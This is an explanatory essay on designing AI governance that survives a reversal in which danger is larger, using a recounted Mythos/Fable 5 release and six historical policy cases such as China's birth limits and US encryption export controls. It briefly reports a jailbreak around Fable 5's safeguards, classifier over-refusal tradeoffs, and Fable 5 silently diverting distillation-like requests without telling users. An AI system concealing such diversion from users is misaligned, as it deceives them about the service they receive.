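# Designing AI governance that stays sound if the feared risk reverses direction

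## What it means for a risk to reverse direction

AI governance consists of the laws, official orders and company policies that determine who may build, run and use artificial intelligence, and on what terms. People usually write each rule with one danger in mind. Sometimes the opposite danger turns out to be larger, and the rule then adds to the harm. The release of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, shows how this could happen.

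In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and did not release it to the public. It gave roughly 50 partner organisations access so they could fix their own code before attackers had a comparable tool. By early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

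The arrangement also left one private company choosing who could defend themselves. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that limiting access was sensible but calls Anthropic the "effective arbiter" of which infrastructure deserves protection. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes how the US government then intervened. An executive order of June 2 provided for federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. On June 9 Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, with added safeguards. Three days later Amazon told White House officials of a way around those safeguards (a jailbreak), and the White House placed both models under export controls covering all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the order too complex to apply selectively and withdrew the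 models for everyone. On June 30, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls after a review.

The forum post describes Anthropic's conduct as responsible. In a few years, however, the larger danger could come from one of the few companies or agencies with a capability that nobody outside can match or check. Every measure that kept Mythos from attackers would then also have strengthened the people the public had reason to fear.

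### Direction and size

A risk reverses direction when the larger danger turns out to be the opposite of the one a rule was meant to prevent. This differs from misjudging only the size of a danger. Suppose a government believes that restricting a model prevents 10 units of harm from attackers and adds 4 units through the power it gives to those who keep access, for a net benefit of 6. If attackers would have done only 6 units of harm, the net benefit is 2. The government overrated the restriction and might sensibly relax it, but was right to restrict. Now suppose the estimate of 10 was correct, but concentrating power adds 12 units of harm. The restriction then does more harm than it prevents, and repeal may not go far enough, since a rule that widens access could do better than no rule.

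A large enough error about the size of a risk is also an error about its direction, because it changes which danger is greater. Measures that reduce one risk also commonly cause other harms. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats risk regulation as a combination of reduced risks and countervailing harms. Reversal is the special case in which the countervailing harm grows larger than the harm prevented.

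In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) draw a parallel distinction in statistics between errors of sign, where an estimate points the wrong way, and errors of magnitude. Their example is a study of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than the others. Earlier research on birth ratios suggested that any real difference would be far below 1 point. If the true difference were 0.1 points, a statistically significant result from a study of that size would have a 46% chance of pointing the wrong way and would exaggerate the effect by a factor of 77 on average. In a study with an 80% chance of detecting the true effect, the risk of a wrong sign falls to about one in a million.

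These percentages do not carry over to policy, where there is rarely anything like a repeatable experiment, but the pattern probably does. A rule's net effect is the difference between two uncertain quantities. When both dangers are large and close in size, even good evidence about each may leave it unclear whether the rule does more good than harm.

### Four routes to reversal

A rule can be right when it starts and wrong two years later because the world has changed. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. Once attackers can download something as strong as Mythos, a restriction on Mythos no longer stops them, but it still keeps the tool from defenders who weren't given access. The remedy is to tie the rule to the fact it depends on, in this case the gap between the two kinds of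 model, and to have someone monitor that fact. This can be done with a trigger, which is a condition set in advance that starts, changes or ends a duty when it is met.

Evidence can change even when the risks themselves do not. People may learn late that the feared danger was always the smaller one, perhaps because the early studies were weak or because nobody had measured the opposite harm. A policy trigger tied to outside events won't activate in this case, because no such event occurs. It helps to give researchers the funding and access to measure both harms, and to set a date by which someone with authority must act on their results.

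Policy can also succeed so well that it creates the opposite problem. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explained how in a November 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, excerpted in *Quotes*, a compilation of remarks on how AI safety work can backfire. Keeping the number of developers small makes it easier for them to coordinate and for an outside body to regulate them. But if this works, a very small group holds a very powerful technology, and Toner thinks such groups have a bad historical record. Because the rule itself produces the new danger, policymakers can foresee it and write in a point at which tightening stops. Repealing the rule outright is risky because a low rate of attacks may only mean that the rule is working, so officials would do better to ease it in steps and monitor both harms.

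In other cases both dangers were present from the start, and people have only shifted their attention from one to the other. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Toner, observed that many obvious measures against losing control of AI systems make the concentration of power worse, and vice versa. He added that similarly informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. When estimates vary this much, an election or a news story can reverse a policy even though nobody has learned anything new. Reviewing the policy more often would mostly let it change with the news. Whoever writes the policy needs to name both dangers at the outset and state what would count as evidence of each.

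To tell why a risk has reversed direction, it helps to ask what a well-informed person would have thought of the rule when it began. If they would have been right to support it, either the world has changed or the rule has overcorrected. If supporting it would have been a mistake that nobody could yet detect, the evidence has changed. If they would already have warned of the opposite danger, people's attention has shifted.

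*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends adaptive regulation, in which regulators plan from the start how they will collect evidence and revise the rules, as the default for new technologies. The paper argues that early information is scarce and the technologies keep changing. This approach works well when the evidence or the world has changed, but it handles shifts of attention badly, because rules designed to be easy to revise can easily be revised for poor reasons.

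### Models, weights and classifiers

An AI model such as Mythos consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that a program uses to turn a request into an answer. Training sets these numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model and train it further, for instance to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

In a closed release the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and customers send their requests over the internet. The developer can log those requests, block some of them, or withdraw the model altogether, as Anthropic did in June. In an open-weight release the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. It cannot call the copies back. (Open source is a broader term, which usually implies that the training code, and sometimes the data, are public too.)

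A safety classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads requests or answers and estimates how likely each is to be dangerous. If the estimate is above some threshold, the system blocks the request or diverts it. Fable 5 passed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

A classifier can wrongly flag a legitimate request (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). Suppose a million requests include 100 dangerous ones, and the classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It stops 95 dangerous requests, misses 5, and flags 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the flagged requests are harmless. Raising the threshold for flagging blocks fewer legitimate requests but lets more dangerous ones through, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better classifier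 reduces both errors at once. A week before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic wrote that making safeguards both strong and precise enough was a major challenge, and that to its knowledge no developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release.

### Three tensions in AI policy

Concentration is the gathering of AI capability, and the power it gives, in a few firms or governments. Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities to many actors. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad* gives two reasons to fear proliferation. Advanced AI may make hugely destructive weapons cheap, and training costs fall quickly, so being lax early makes later enforcement more intrusive and less effective. Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, in an interview with Qureshi, warns about concentration, in which a small elite could gain de facto control over global political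 and economic decisions, perhaps gradually. Someone can hold both fears. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons but still objects to a handful of companies deciding who works at the frontier. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would go as far as compelling access, by barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days.

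Those who favour closed weights fear that publishing a model's weights allows misuse that nobody can stop or trace. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, notes that misuse is harder to stop and trace with open-weight models. Those who favour open weights fear dependence and the loss of outside scrutiny. The Stimson Center points out that the June export controls showed other countries how easily Washington could cut them off. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers of release based on demonstrated safety.

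A third dispute is over when an AI system should refuse an individual request. People who worry most about misuse, the deliberate use of a system to cause harm, picture a determined user who rewords a request until the model helps with a bioweapon. Their opponents worry about over-refusal, the refusal or blocking of legitimate requests. They picture a security tester or a biologist whom the system turns away, and a company that decides what everyone may ask. One example is Fable 5, which at first diverted requests that looked like distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, without telling the user. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the diversion visible on June 11.

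### Rules that move one way or both

A one-way rule can move in only one direction, either in law or in practice. It has the same defect as a thermostat that controls only a heater, which works in winter but can't cool a room in a heatwave. A statute that lets an agency add technologies to a control list, with no procedure for removing them, is one-way in law. A rule that officials may tighten on suspicion but loosen only on proof is likely to become one-way in practice.

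A two-sided rule is one that officials can tighten or loosen by the same procedure and on the same standard of evidence. The shared standard matters as much as the ability to move the rule both ways. If a single warning is enough to tighten a rule but loosening it requires three experts to sign a certificate, the rule will usually be too strict. People who think one danger is much worse than the other can start the rule at a strict level, and it is still two-sided if officials can move it in either direction from there.

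The fallback state is the legal position that applies if a rule expires or is suspended. For the room, it is the temperature that the walls and weather produce when the power fails, which can be pleasant or deadly depending on the season. When the Commerce Department lifted its limits on Mythos and Fable, Anthropic mostly regained the choice of who could use them. That relieved people who feared government control of the models but did little for those who feared company control.

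### Where the idea does not apply

Some dangers, such as engineered pandemics, have no plausible opposite. A rule against them can still block too much useful work, depending largely on how broadly it is written. A ban on supplying working instructions for a pandemic pathogen blocks almost nothing of value, so it hardly needs a mechanism for loosening it. A filter on all questions about viruses does need one, because it could hold up vaccine research. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, drew a similar distinction between causes in remarks that *Quotes* reproduces. He said that some people would give parts of global health a lower priority, but that the field lacks the "directional ambiguity" of AI, where some coalition wants the exact opposite of whatever one is trying to do.

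Doubt about direction is also not, by itself, a reason to do nothing. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns legislators against hasty laws and suggests that inaction may be the best option. That could be right for a given technology, but it requires an argument about what happens without a new rule, because somebody still decides who gets access. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that governance cannot rest on probability estimates alone when the possible losses are lopsided and information is incomplete. This is a fair reason to act early against loss of control, the danger the paper studies, but it helps less when severe and lasting harm is possible in either direction.

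*Quotes* is more sceptical, and doubts that anyone can call an intervention against catastrophic AI risk good or bad on balance without an arbitrary judgment. If so, the same doubt applies to the decision not to intervene. The Lawfare essay allows some regulation, but asks that it have a limited duration and a guard against creeping scope.

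## Six policies whose central worry reversed

The six policies below, all from governments or medical bodies, were chosen because the worry behind each one reversed or faded. They can show how a reversal happens, how long it takes and who is harmed, but not how often reversals occur. Many other rules, such as the bans on lead in petrol, address a danger that never reversed.

### Natural gas in American power stations

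In the mid-1970s, soon after the 1973 oil crisis, American natural gas suppliers had to cut deliveries to some customers. Politicians concluded that the country was running short of both oil and gas and should save them for people who had no substitute.

The *Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act of 1978* barred new U.S. power stations from using natural gas or oil as their main fuel and required them to be capable of burning coal or another alternative. Existing stations had to stop burning gas by 1990 (Gordon, 1979, *The Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act of 1978*). The Department of Energy could grant exemptions, for example where coal would cost substantially more than imported oil, and Congress let the department write most of the criteria.

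Within six months there was contrary evidence, a gas surplus that the industry called a "bubble". In May 1979 the department issued its interim rules for new stations and also began exempting utilities that wanted to burn gas in place of oil. The Energy Bar Association's *Report of The Committee On Coal Conversion* (1980) counted more than 1,000 applications and well over 200 exemptions. In October 1979 a Carter administration review group advised the department to consider ending the programme for utilities, because the high price of oil and gas would drive them to other fuels anyway.

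Gordon had reached much the same view. Another 1978 law let gas prices rise, which made more gas available. After accounting for that, the department expected the conversion rules to cut oil and gas use in 1990 by 1.3 quadrillion British thermal units, which Gordon called trivial. The cut was less than 2% of the energy the country had used in 1978.

GAO's *"Off-Gas" Provisions of the Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act* (1981) gives stronger evidence that the law could increase the danger it addressed, rather than merely impose a wasteful rule. GAO, the audit office of Congress, surveyed gas-burning utilities and heard from 144, of which 113 expected the 1990 deadline to affect them. Their most common plan, measured by generating capacity, was to switch from gas to oil. They reported that this could consume as much as 414,000 extra barrels of oil a day, although the law's first stated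 purpose was to reduce oil imports. The outcome depended on how many exemptions the department granted. GAO also still worried about future gas supplies, because producers were extracting gas faster than they added to reserves.

Congress had repealed the 1990 deadline earlier that year. The ban on new stations lasted until May 21, 1987, eight and a half years after the Act and eight years after the first exemptions. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 100-42* (1987) kept only a requirement that the owner of a new station certify that the station could use coal or another alternative fuel.

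Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the ban from those of other changes in the electricity industry in the 1980s. EIA's *Most electric generating capacity additions in the last decade were natural gas-fired* (2011) lists the Act among the reasons companies added little gas capacity, along with slower growth in demand, overbuilding in the 1970s, and gas shortages and price rises. Gordon had expected utilities to choose coal or nuclear power in any case. But a power station can long outlast the law that influenced its design. Most of the coal capacity still running in 2021 dated from the 1970s and 1980s, according to EIA's *Of the operating U.S. coal-fired power plants, 28% plan to retire* (2021). After the repeal, gas use in power stations more than doubled, from 2.6 trillion cubic feet in 1988 to 5.7 trillion in 2002.

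The exemptions limited the damage, but they probably also made repeal less urgent, since a utility that could get one had less reason to fight the law. The coal industry opposed even the exemptions. Repeal also became part of a larger argument about gas prices. In February 1983 the administration proposed repealing the Act as part of a comprehensive gas bill (Energy Bar Association, 1983). The broader packages did not pass, but a narrower bill dealing mainly with the failed rule did in 1987. When President Reagan signed it, he noted that he had proposed comprehensive legislation three times and that price decontrol was still missing (Reagan Library, 1987).

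### Training places for American doctors

This worry had already reversed once. In the mid-1960s the federal health department announced a shortage of 50,000 doctors, and Congress spent the next decade paying medical schools to expand. *The Expanding Physician Supply and Health Policy* (Ginzberg, Brann and colleagues, 1981) recounts a 1966 meeting where only two participants, both economists, questioned the need for more doctors. Ginzberg was one of them. By 1976 Congress had declared the shortage over.

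In September 1980 a federal advisory committee (GMENAC) forecast a surplus of 70,000 doctors by 1990 and 145,000 by 2000. People feared a surplus mainly because of its cost. By the conventional estimate, doctors' decisions accounted for about 70% of health spending, so 30% more doctors might raise spending by up to 21%. Ginzberg and colleagues treated that as a rough guess, and thought a larger supply of specialists might even save money. The American College of Physicians, in its response, quoted GMENAC's own warning that its method was "still in its infancy".

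The rule came 17 years later, in the Balanced Budget Act of 1997. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, pays hospitals to train residents, the medical graduates who work under supervision before they practise independently. The Act limited the number of residents for whom most hospitals could claim payment, based on how many they had in 1996. Besides the fear of a surplus, the limit had a budgetary motive. *Case Overview, Medicare Funding of Graduate Medical Education* describes the training payments as one of many targets in a drive to balance the federal budget.

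Experts already disagreed widely when Congress acted. California Healthline's *PHYSICIAN SURPLUS* compared forecasts for the year 2000 that ranged from 31,000 surplus doctors to 165,000. The lowest came from Richard Cooper, who expected the surplus to shrink steeply after 2010 and thought it too small to justify a change in policy. It was harder to judge how many doctors the country would need than to predict how many it would have. The Robert Graham Center found that GMENAC's projection of supply came within 5% of the actual number in 2000.

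Later forecasts predicted shortages. In 2017 the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) projected a shortage of 40,800 to 104,900 doctors by 2030 (American Hospital Association, *AAMC updates physician shortage projections*, 2017). The AAMC's March 2024 report projected a shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 by 2036. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration, projected a shortage of 187,130 for 2037 (*The National Physician Shortage*, 2025), then one of 141,160 for 2038 (Becker's Physician Leadership, *The current state of the physician workforce*, 2026). These estimates differ greatly in size, and the AAMC represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, which would benefit from more funding. After two reversals in fifty years, a third would not be very surprising.

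Congress waited 23 years before it funded a significant number of additional places, 1,000 in a spending law of December 2020. It left the general cap in place, and Medicare has released the new places slowly, giving 200 to 99 hospitals in one round. By comparison, the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Graduate Medical Education* (2025) reports that Medicare's direct training payments supported 116,431 full-time positions in fiscal year 2023.

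It is unclear how many fewer doctors were trained because of the cap, since hospitals found other money. In 2018, 70% of them trained more residents than at least one of Medicare's two payment caps allowed for, according to GAO's *Physician Workforce*. The AAMC points out that almost 74 million people live in areas short of primary care, but that is partly because of where doctors choose to work, which a higher cap would not by itself change.

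Loosening this rule costs the federal government money, while any costs of keeping it don't appear in a budget. In 2017, hospitals supported a bill to add 15,000 places over five years, and a later American Hospital Association notice shows them backing such a bill again when the projected shortage had grown. Congress had also tied the cap to a past year rather than to any measure of need, so a change in the forecasts did not oblige anyone to reconsider it.

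### Peanuts for infants

Doctors in the 1990s suspected that feeding peanuts to babies, whose guts and immune systems are immature, could cause a lasting allergy. In 1998 the British health department advised allergy-prone families to keep peanuts from children until age three, and in 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice for high-risk infants, both without a trial to support it.

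Peanut allergy still became more common. Telephone surveys led by the allergist Scott Sicherer put the rate among American children at 0.4% in 1997 and 1.4% in 2008. The rise had begun before the advice, so by itself it proves little about the advice's effect. A 2008 comparison by George Du Toit and colleagues provided stronger evidence. It found the allergy in 1.85% of Jewish schoolchildren in Britain, where parents rarely gave infants peanuts, and 0.17% in Israel, where babies commonly eat a peanut snack. That year the American academy withdrew its advice for lack of evidence, but did not yet recommend giving infants peanuts.

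The same researchers then ran a randomised trial, LEAP (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015. They enrolled 640 infants aged 4 to 10 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both, and excluded those whose skin test already showed a strong reaction to peanut. Half the families avoided peanut until the child was five. The others fed their child at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week. Among children who had no skin reaction at the start, 13.7% of those who avoided peanut were allergic to it at age five, compared with 1.9% of those who ate it. Among children with a mild reaction at the start, the rates were 35.3% and 10.6%.

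American guidelines changed fully in January 2017, 17 years after the academy's original advice. They recommended giving peanut to the infants at highest risk at 4 to 6 months, after testing them for existing allergy. In October 2025 Stanislaw Gabryszewski and colleagues reported in *Pediatrics* that diagnosed peanut allergy among young children at a group of American practices had fallen from 0.79% before the new guidance to 0.45% after it. The study compared medical records from the two periods, so other changes may have contributed to the fall, but the result is consistent with the trial's.

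Going by the LEAP figures, about one in every eight or nine high-risk infants without a skin reaction whose parents followed the old advice developed an allergy that early feeding would have prevented. Most such allergies last for life. Nobody knows how many families avoided peanut because of the advice, so there is no reliable national total of preventable cases.

It helped that researchers could test the question by assigning families at random, waiting five years and measuring the harm in dispute. Medical bodies could then change their advice without new legislation. Parents were harder to persuade, because they see a baby react to a first taste of peanut, while an allergy caused by avoidance appears later and looks like bad luck.

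### Birth limits in China

Chinese leaders in the late 1970s feared that a population of nearly a billion would outgrow the country's food supply and hold back its economy. Song Jian, a missile scientist, projected that the population would exceed 4 billion by 2080 if women went on having three children each.

On September 25, 1980, the Central Committee of China's Communist Party published an open letter asking party members to have only one child. Local officials enforced the limit with fines, and in many places with forced abortions and sterilisations. Chinese health statistics record more than 20 million sterilisations in 1983 alone. From 1984, the government let many rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl.

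Births per woman had already fallen from nearly six in 1970 to below three by the time of the letter. In the early 1990s they dropped below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself. The 2000 census implied a rate of about 1.2, but officials assumed families were hiding children and used a figure near 1.8 instead. In 2004 a group of Chinese demographers petitioned the government to relax the limit, without success.

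The national two-child policy began in January 2016, more than 35 years after the letter and roughly 25 years after fertility fell below replacement. A three-child policy followed in 2021. Neither produced a lasting recovery in births, which rose briefly in 2016 and then fell almost every year. China's National Bureau of Statistics counted 7.92 million births in 2025, down from 9.54 million in 2024. The population shrank by 3.39 million in 2025.

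Experts disagree about how much of this the policy caused. The government has credited it with preventing 400 million births. The demographers Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang rejected that figure in 2013, arguing that most of the fall came before the one-child limit and that fertility also dropped sharply in countries without one. If they are right, the policy contributed less to today's shortage of young people than its critics often suppose, and was less necessary than its defenders claim. Other harms are easier to attribute to the policy. Families who could have only one or two children and wanted a son used ultrasound to select one, and by the 2010 census about 118 boys were born for every 100 girls.

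The open letter had suggested that a different policy might be possible in 30 years, but the Party set no procedure for acting on that suggestion, and the date passed. A large family-planning bureaucracy depended on the limit for its work, and local governments collected the fines. In March 2013 the government merged the family-planning commission into the health ministry. Eight months later it announced the first substantial loosening, for couples in which either partner was an only child. Ending the limit restored a choice to parents, but by then many people no longer wanted a second child. The government has since reversed direction and now pays parents of young children.

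### Export limits on encryption

American intelligence agencies feared that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals would buy encryption software that the agencies couldn't break. The government therefore classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Under a 1992 arrangement, companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software with secret keys of up to 40 bits.

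A 40-bit key is one of about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and each additional bit doubles the number an attacker has to try. Exported software also used a second kind of key to agree on the secret key at the start of a connection, and the government generally limited this second kind to 512 bits. Because web servers had to work with both American and foreign browsers, programmers built weak "export-grade" options into the same software as the strong ones.

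In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to break a message that Netscape's browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took eight days. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the drawbacks. By then banks and shops were moving online, and weak encryption exposed ordinary commerce to thieves. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days.

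The government raised the limit in stages and removed most restrictions on retail software in January 2000, eight years after the 40-bit arrangement. But the old options stayed in the software, and in 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit them.

Researchers disclosed the FREAK attack that March. An attacker who controls part of the network intercepts a browser's opening message and asks the server for an export-grade key instead. Because of a programming error, many browsers accepted the weak key even though they had not requested it. By then, breaking a 512-bit key took about seven hours and roughly $100 of rented computing, and many servers reused a single key for long periods.

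Logjam, disclosed in May, attacked a different way of agreeing on keys, in which both computers do arithmetic with a shared prime number. David Adrian and colleagues found that 8.4% of the million most popular websites with secure connections still supported the 512-bit version. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, and after a week of preparation for it, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. Browser makers had to stop accepting primes this short, which were left over from a restriction the government had abandoned 15 years earlier. It is not known how many people criminals or spies attacked this way.

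Cheap public demonstrations helped change the policy, as did software companies that were losing foreign sales. Secrecy hindered the change, because the agencies could say that classified evidence supported the limits. The Research Council's committee, most of whose members had security clearances, answered that people could reasonably debate the policy without such evidence. Police and intelligence agencies still complain that encryption blocks investigations, so the original fear did not prove false. But the balance changed because far more of ordinary life came to depend on encryption than anyone had considered when the limits began.

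### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert it into bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some feared that a modified strain would escape the laboratory and spread a new disease, or carry cancer-causing genes into people. In July 1974 Paul Berg, whose own plans had prompted these fears, published a letter with colleagues asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments.

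In February 1975, about 140 scientists met with lawyers and journalists at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into binding guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities, and required weakened strains of bacteria for riskier work. They also banned a few kinds of experiment.

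Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH then tested the fear by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria under the strictest containment. Their results, published in 1979, showed that the modified bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Infectious disease experts at a 1977 workshop had already concluded that the weakened laboratory strain was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen.

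The first major loosening took effect in January 1979, two and a half years after NIH issued the guidelines. A year later NIH moved most work with the standard laboratory strain to the lowest level of containment, and in 1982 it replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review. But NIH kept the system. Its advisory committee rejected a proposal that year to make the guidelines voluntary, and during the 1980s it added a review of human gene therapy, a new risk.

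The delay still disrupted some research. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months in 1976 and 1977. In 1978 a Harvard team travelled to a military laboratory in England to work on the human insulin gene, because it lacked a suitable facility at home. Even so, bacteria were producing human insulin for patients by 1982.

Several features made adjustment easier. The rules were agency guidelines, and the bills to write them into federal law failed in Congress in 1977 and 1978. A standing committee met regularly to consider changes. The levels allowed NIH to relax the rules for one class of experiment without deciding about the rest. The agency also funded research that could have shown its rules to be too strict or too lax. A fair objection is that biologists had a strong interest in the answer and dominated the early committee. The health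 department responded in 1978 by adding more members from outside science.

The reversal on recombinant DNA was the least complete of the six. The feared hazard proved smaller than people had thought, and the harm from holding back research came to matter more, but nobody showed that every such experiment was safe. NIH could act on that mixed result because it never had to choose between keeping the whole rule and dropping it.

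| Policy | First worry | Later worry | Rule and main change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in US power stations | Gas and oil shortage | Surplus gas, more oil and coal use | 1978; repealed 1987 | 8.5 years |
| US medical residencies | Too many doctors | Too few doctors | 1997; places added by a law of December 2020 | 23 years; cap remains |
| Peanuts for infants | Early eating causes allergy | Avoidance causes allergy | 2000; reversed 2017 | 17 years |
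| Births in China | Too many people | Too few births | 1980; two children for all from 2016 | 35 years |
| US encryption exports | Adversaries with strong encryption | Public with weak encryption | 1992; mostly lifted 2000 | 8 years; flaws found 2015 |
| Recombinant DNA | New diseases from laboratories | Delayed research and medicines | 1976; first major loosening 1979 | 2.5 years |

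## Why rules outlast the danger they were written for

Of the six policies, only the recombinant DNA guidelines loosened within three years. The other five took between eight and 35 years to change, often long after contrary evidence had appeared. Lock-in refers to the forces that keep a rule in place after its justification has gone. American drug approval is a good place to study lock-in. Critics have accused the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, of both too much caution and too much haste, and Congress has acted on both complaints.

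### Five causes of lock-in

Some groups profit from a rule and so have reason to defend it. Suppose a rule costs 300 million people $1 a year each and earns three companies $50 million each. The public loses twice what the companies gain, but few people will campaign over a dollar, while each company can justify spending millions on lobbyists. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms as regulation tightened, so firms that complained about the rules may also have gained from them. In 1987 the FDA proposed allowing dying patients to receive experimental drugs on weaker evidence. Grossman (2016), in *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution*, cites an account in which the FDA commissioner told an activist that the large drug companies' trade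 association "would not live with" the proposal. The companies may have wanted to protect an advantage or feared lawsuits over untested drugs.

People also make investments that depend on a rule. According to Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the drug company Parke-Davis submitted a 27-page report for one product in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968. If the requirement shrinks, a company that has hired staff to produce such a file loses part of its investment. Even managers who dislike a rule may prefer it to learning a new one.

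Passing a new law takes time and political attention, which legislators seldom give to a rule that is merely out of date. Officials tend to work around the old statute instead, as the Department of Energy did with its exemptions for natural gas, which reduces the pressure to repeal it.

The law may make an agency responsible for only one kind of harm. The FDA, for example, had no duty to count the patients who suffered because a good drug arrived late. In 1973 an FDA official told a Senate subcommittee that he knew of no important foreign drug "known to be safe and effective" for which Americans lacked a good alternative. Seidman points out that this claim was close to circular, because the FDA counted a drug as safe and effective only after accepting the evidence for it.

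Officials take more blame for errors that people can see. Doctors and reporters can trace a patient's injury to an approved drug, but when a useful drug is late, patients die of their disease and their families rarely learn that a treatment existed. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner in the mid-1970s, said the agency could find no congressional hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count.

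### The 1962 amendments

A 1938 law required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. They could then sell it unless the FDA objected within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959 on a different problem, expensive new drugs that did little good. His bill would probably have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe.

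The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the existing law because its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the testing inadequate. But companies could distribute unapproved drugs for experimental use with almost no supervision. Doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients. Ten American women who took them early in pregnancy had babies with deformities.

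The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was both safe and effective, and gave FDA control over tests on people. They also removed the time limit on FDA's decisions, so a company could no longer sell its drug if FDA did nothing.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to measure the cost of the 1962 drug amendments. Companies had introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the law. Peltzman estimated that patients saved money on useless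 drugs but lost much more by going without useful ones, for a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. This estimate excludes effects on safety.

This method's weakness is that it attributes to the law everything the model cannot explain. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list other possible causes: scientists might have run short of easy discoveries, safety tests had become more elaborate, and thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious. They compared the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs more lightly until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Treating the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, they estimated that the amendments had multiplied the cost of each new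 American drug by 1.8 to 2.3. Their estimate supports Peltzman's finding on the direction of the effect but not on its full size, and it doesn't show whether patients were worse off overall.

The FDA said that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed in 22 years. The economist Peltzman replied that an unpublished version of the agency's list showed a decline. At the 1973 Senate hearings, Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded the name of one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman said the argument also concerned drugs nobody had developed, which therefore had no names.

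The pharmacologist William Wardell had more influence because he compared specific drugs available in Britain and the United States. The FDA had approved no new heart and circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one sceptical official could block them. The agency removed some bottlenecks, and by 1974 Wardell told Congress that it had improved markedly. The British examples also showed why some people defended caution. Practolol, one of the heart drugs that critics said Americans were missing, turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

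### AIDS and the 1992 reforms

AIDS made the harm of delay visible. Patients were often young, knew which experimental drugs they wanted, and could organise. FDA meant its 1987 rule on early access to help them, but by July 1988 it had granted only one of four requests for AIDS-related drugs. That October, at least 1,000 protesters tried to shut down its headquarters. Eight days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*, FDA announced that it might let companies skip the last phase of testing for promising drugs against diseases such as AIDS and cancer.

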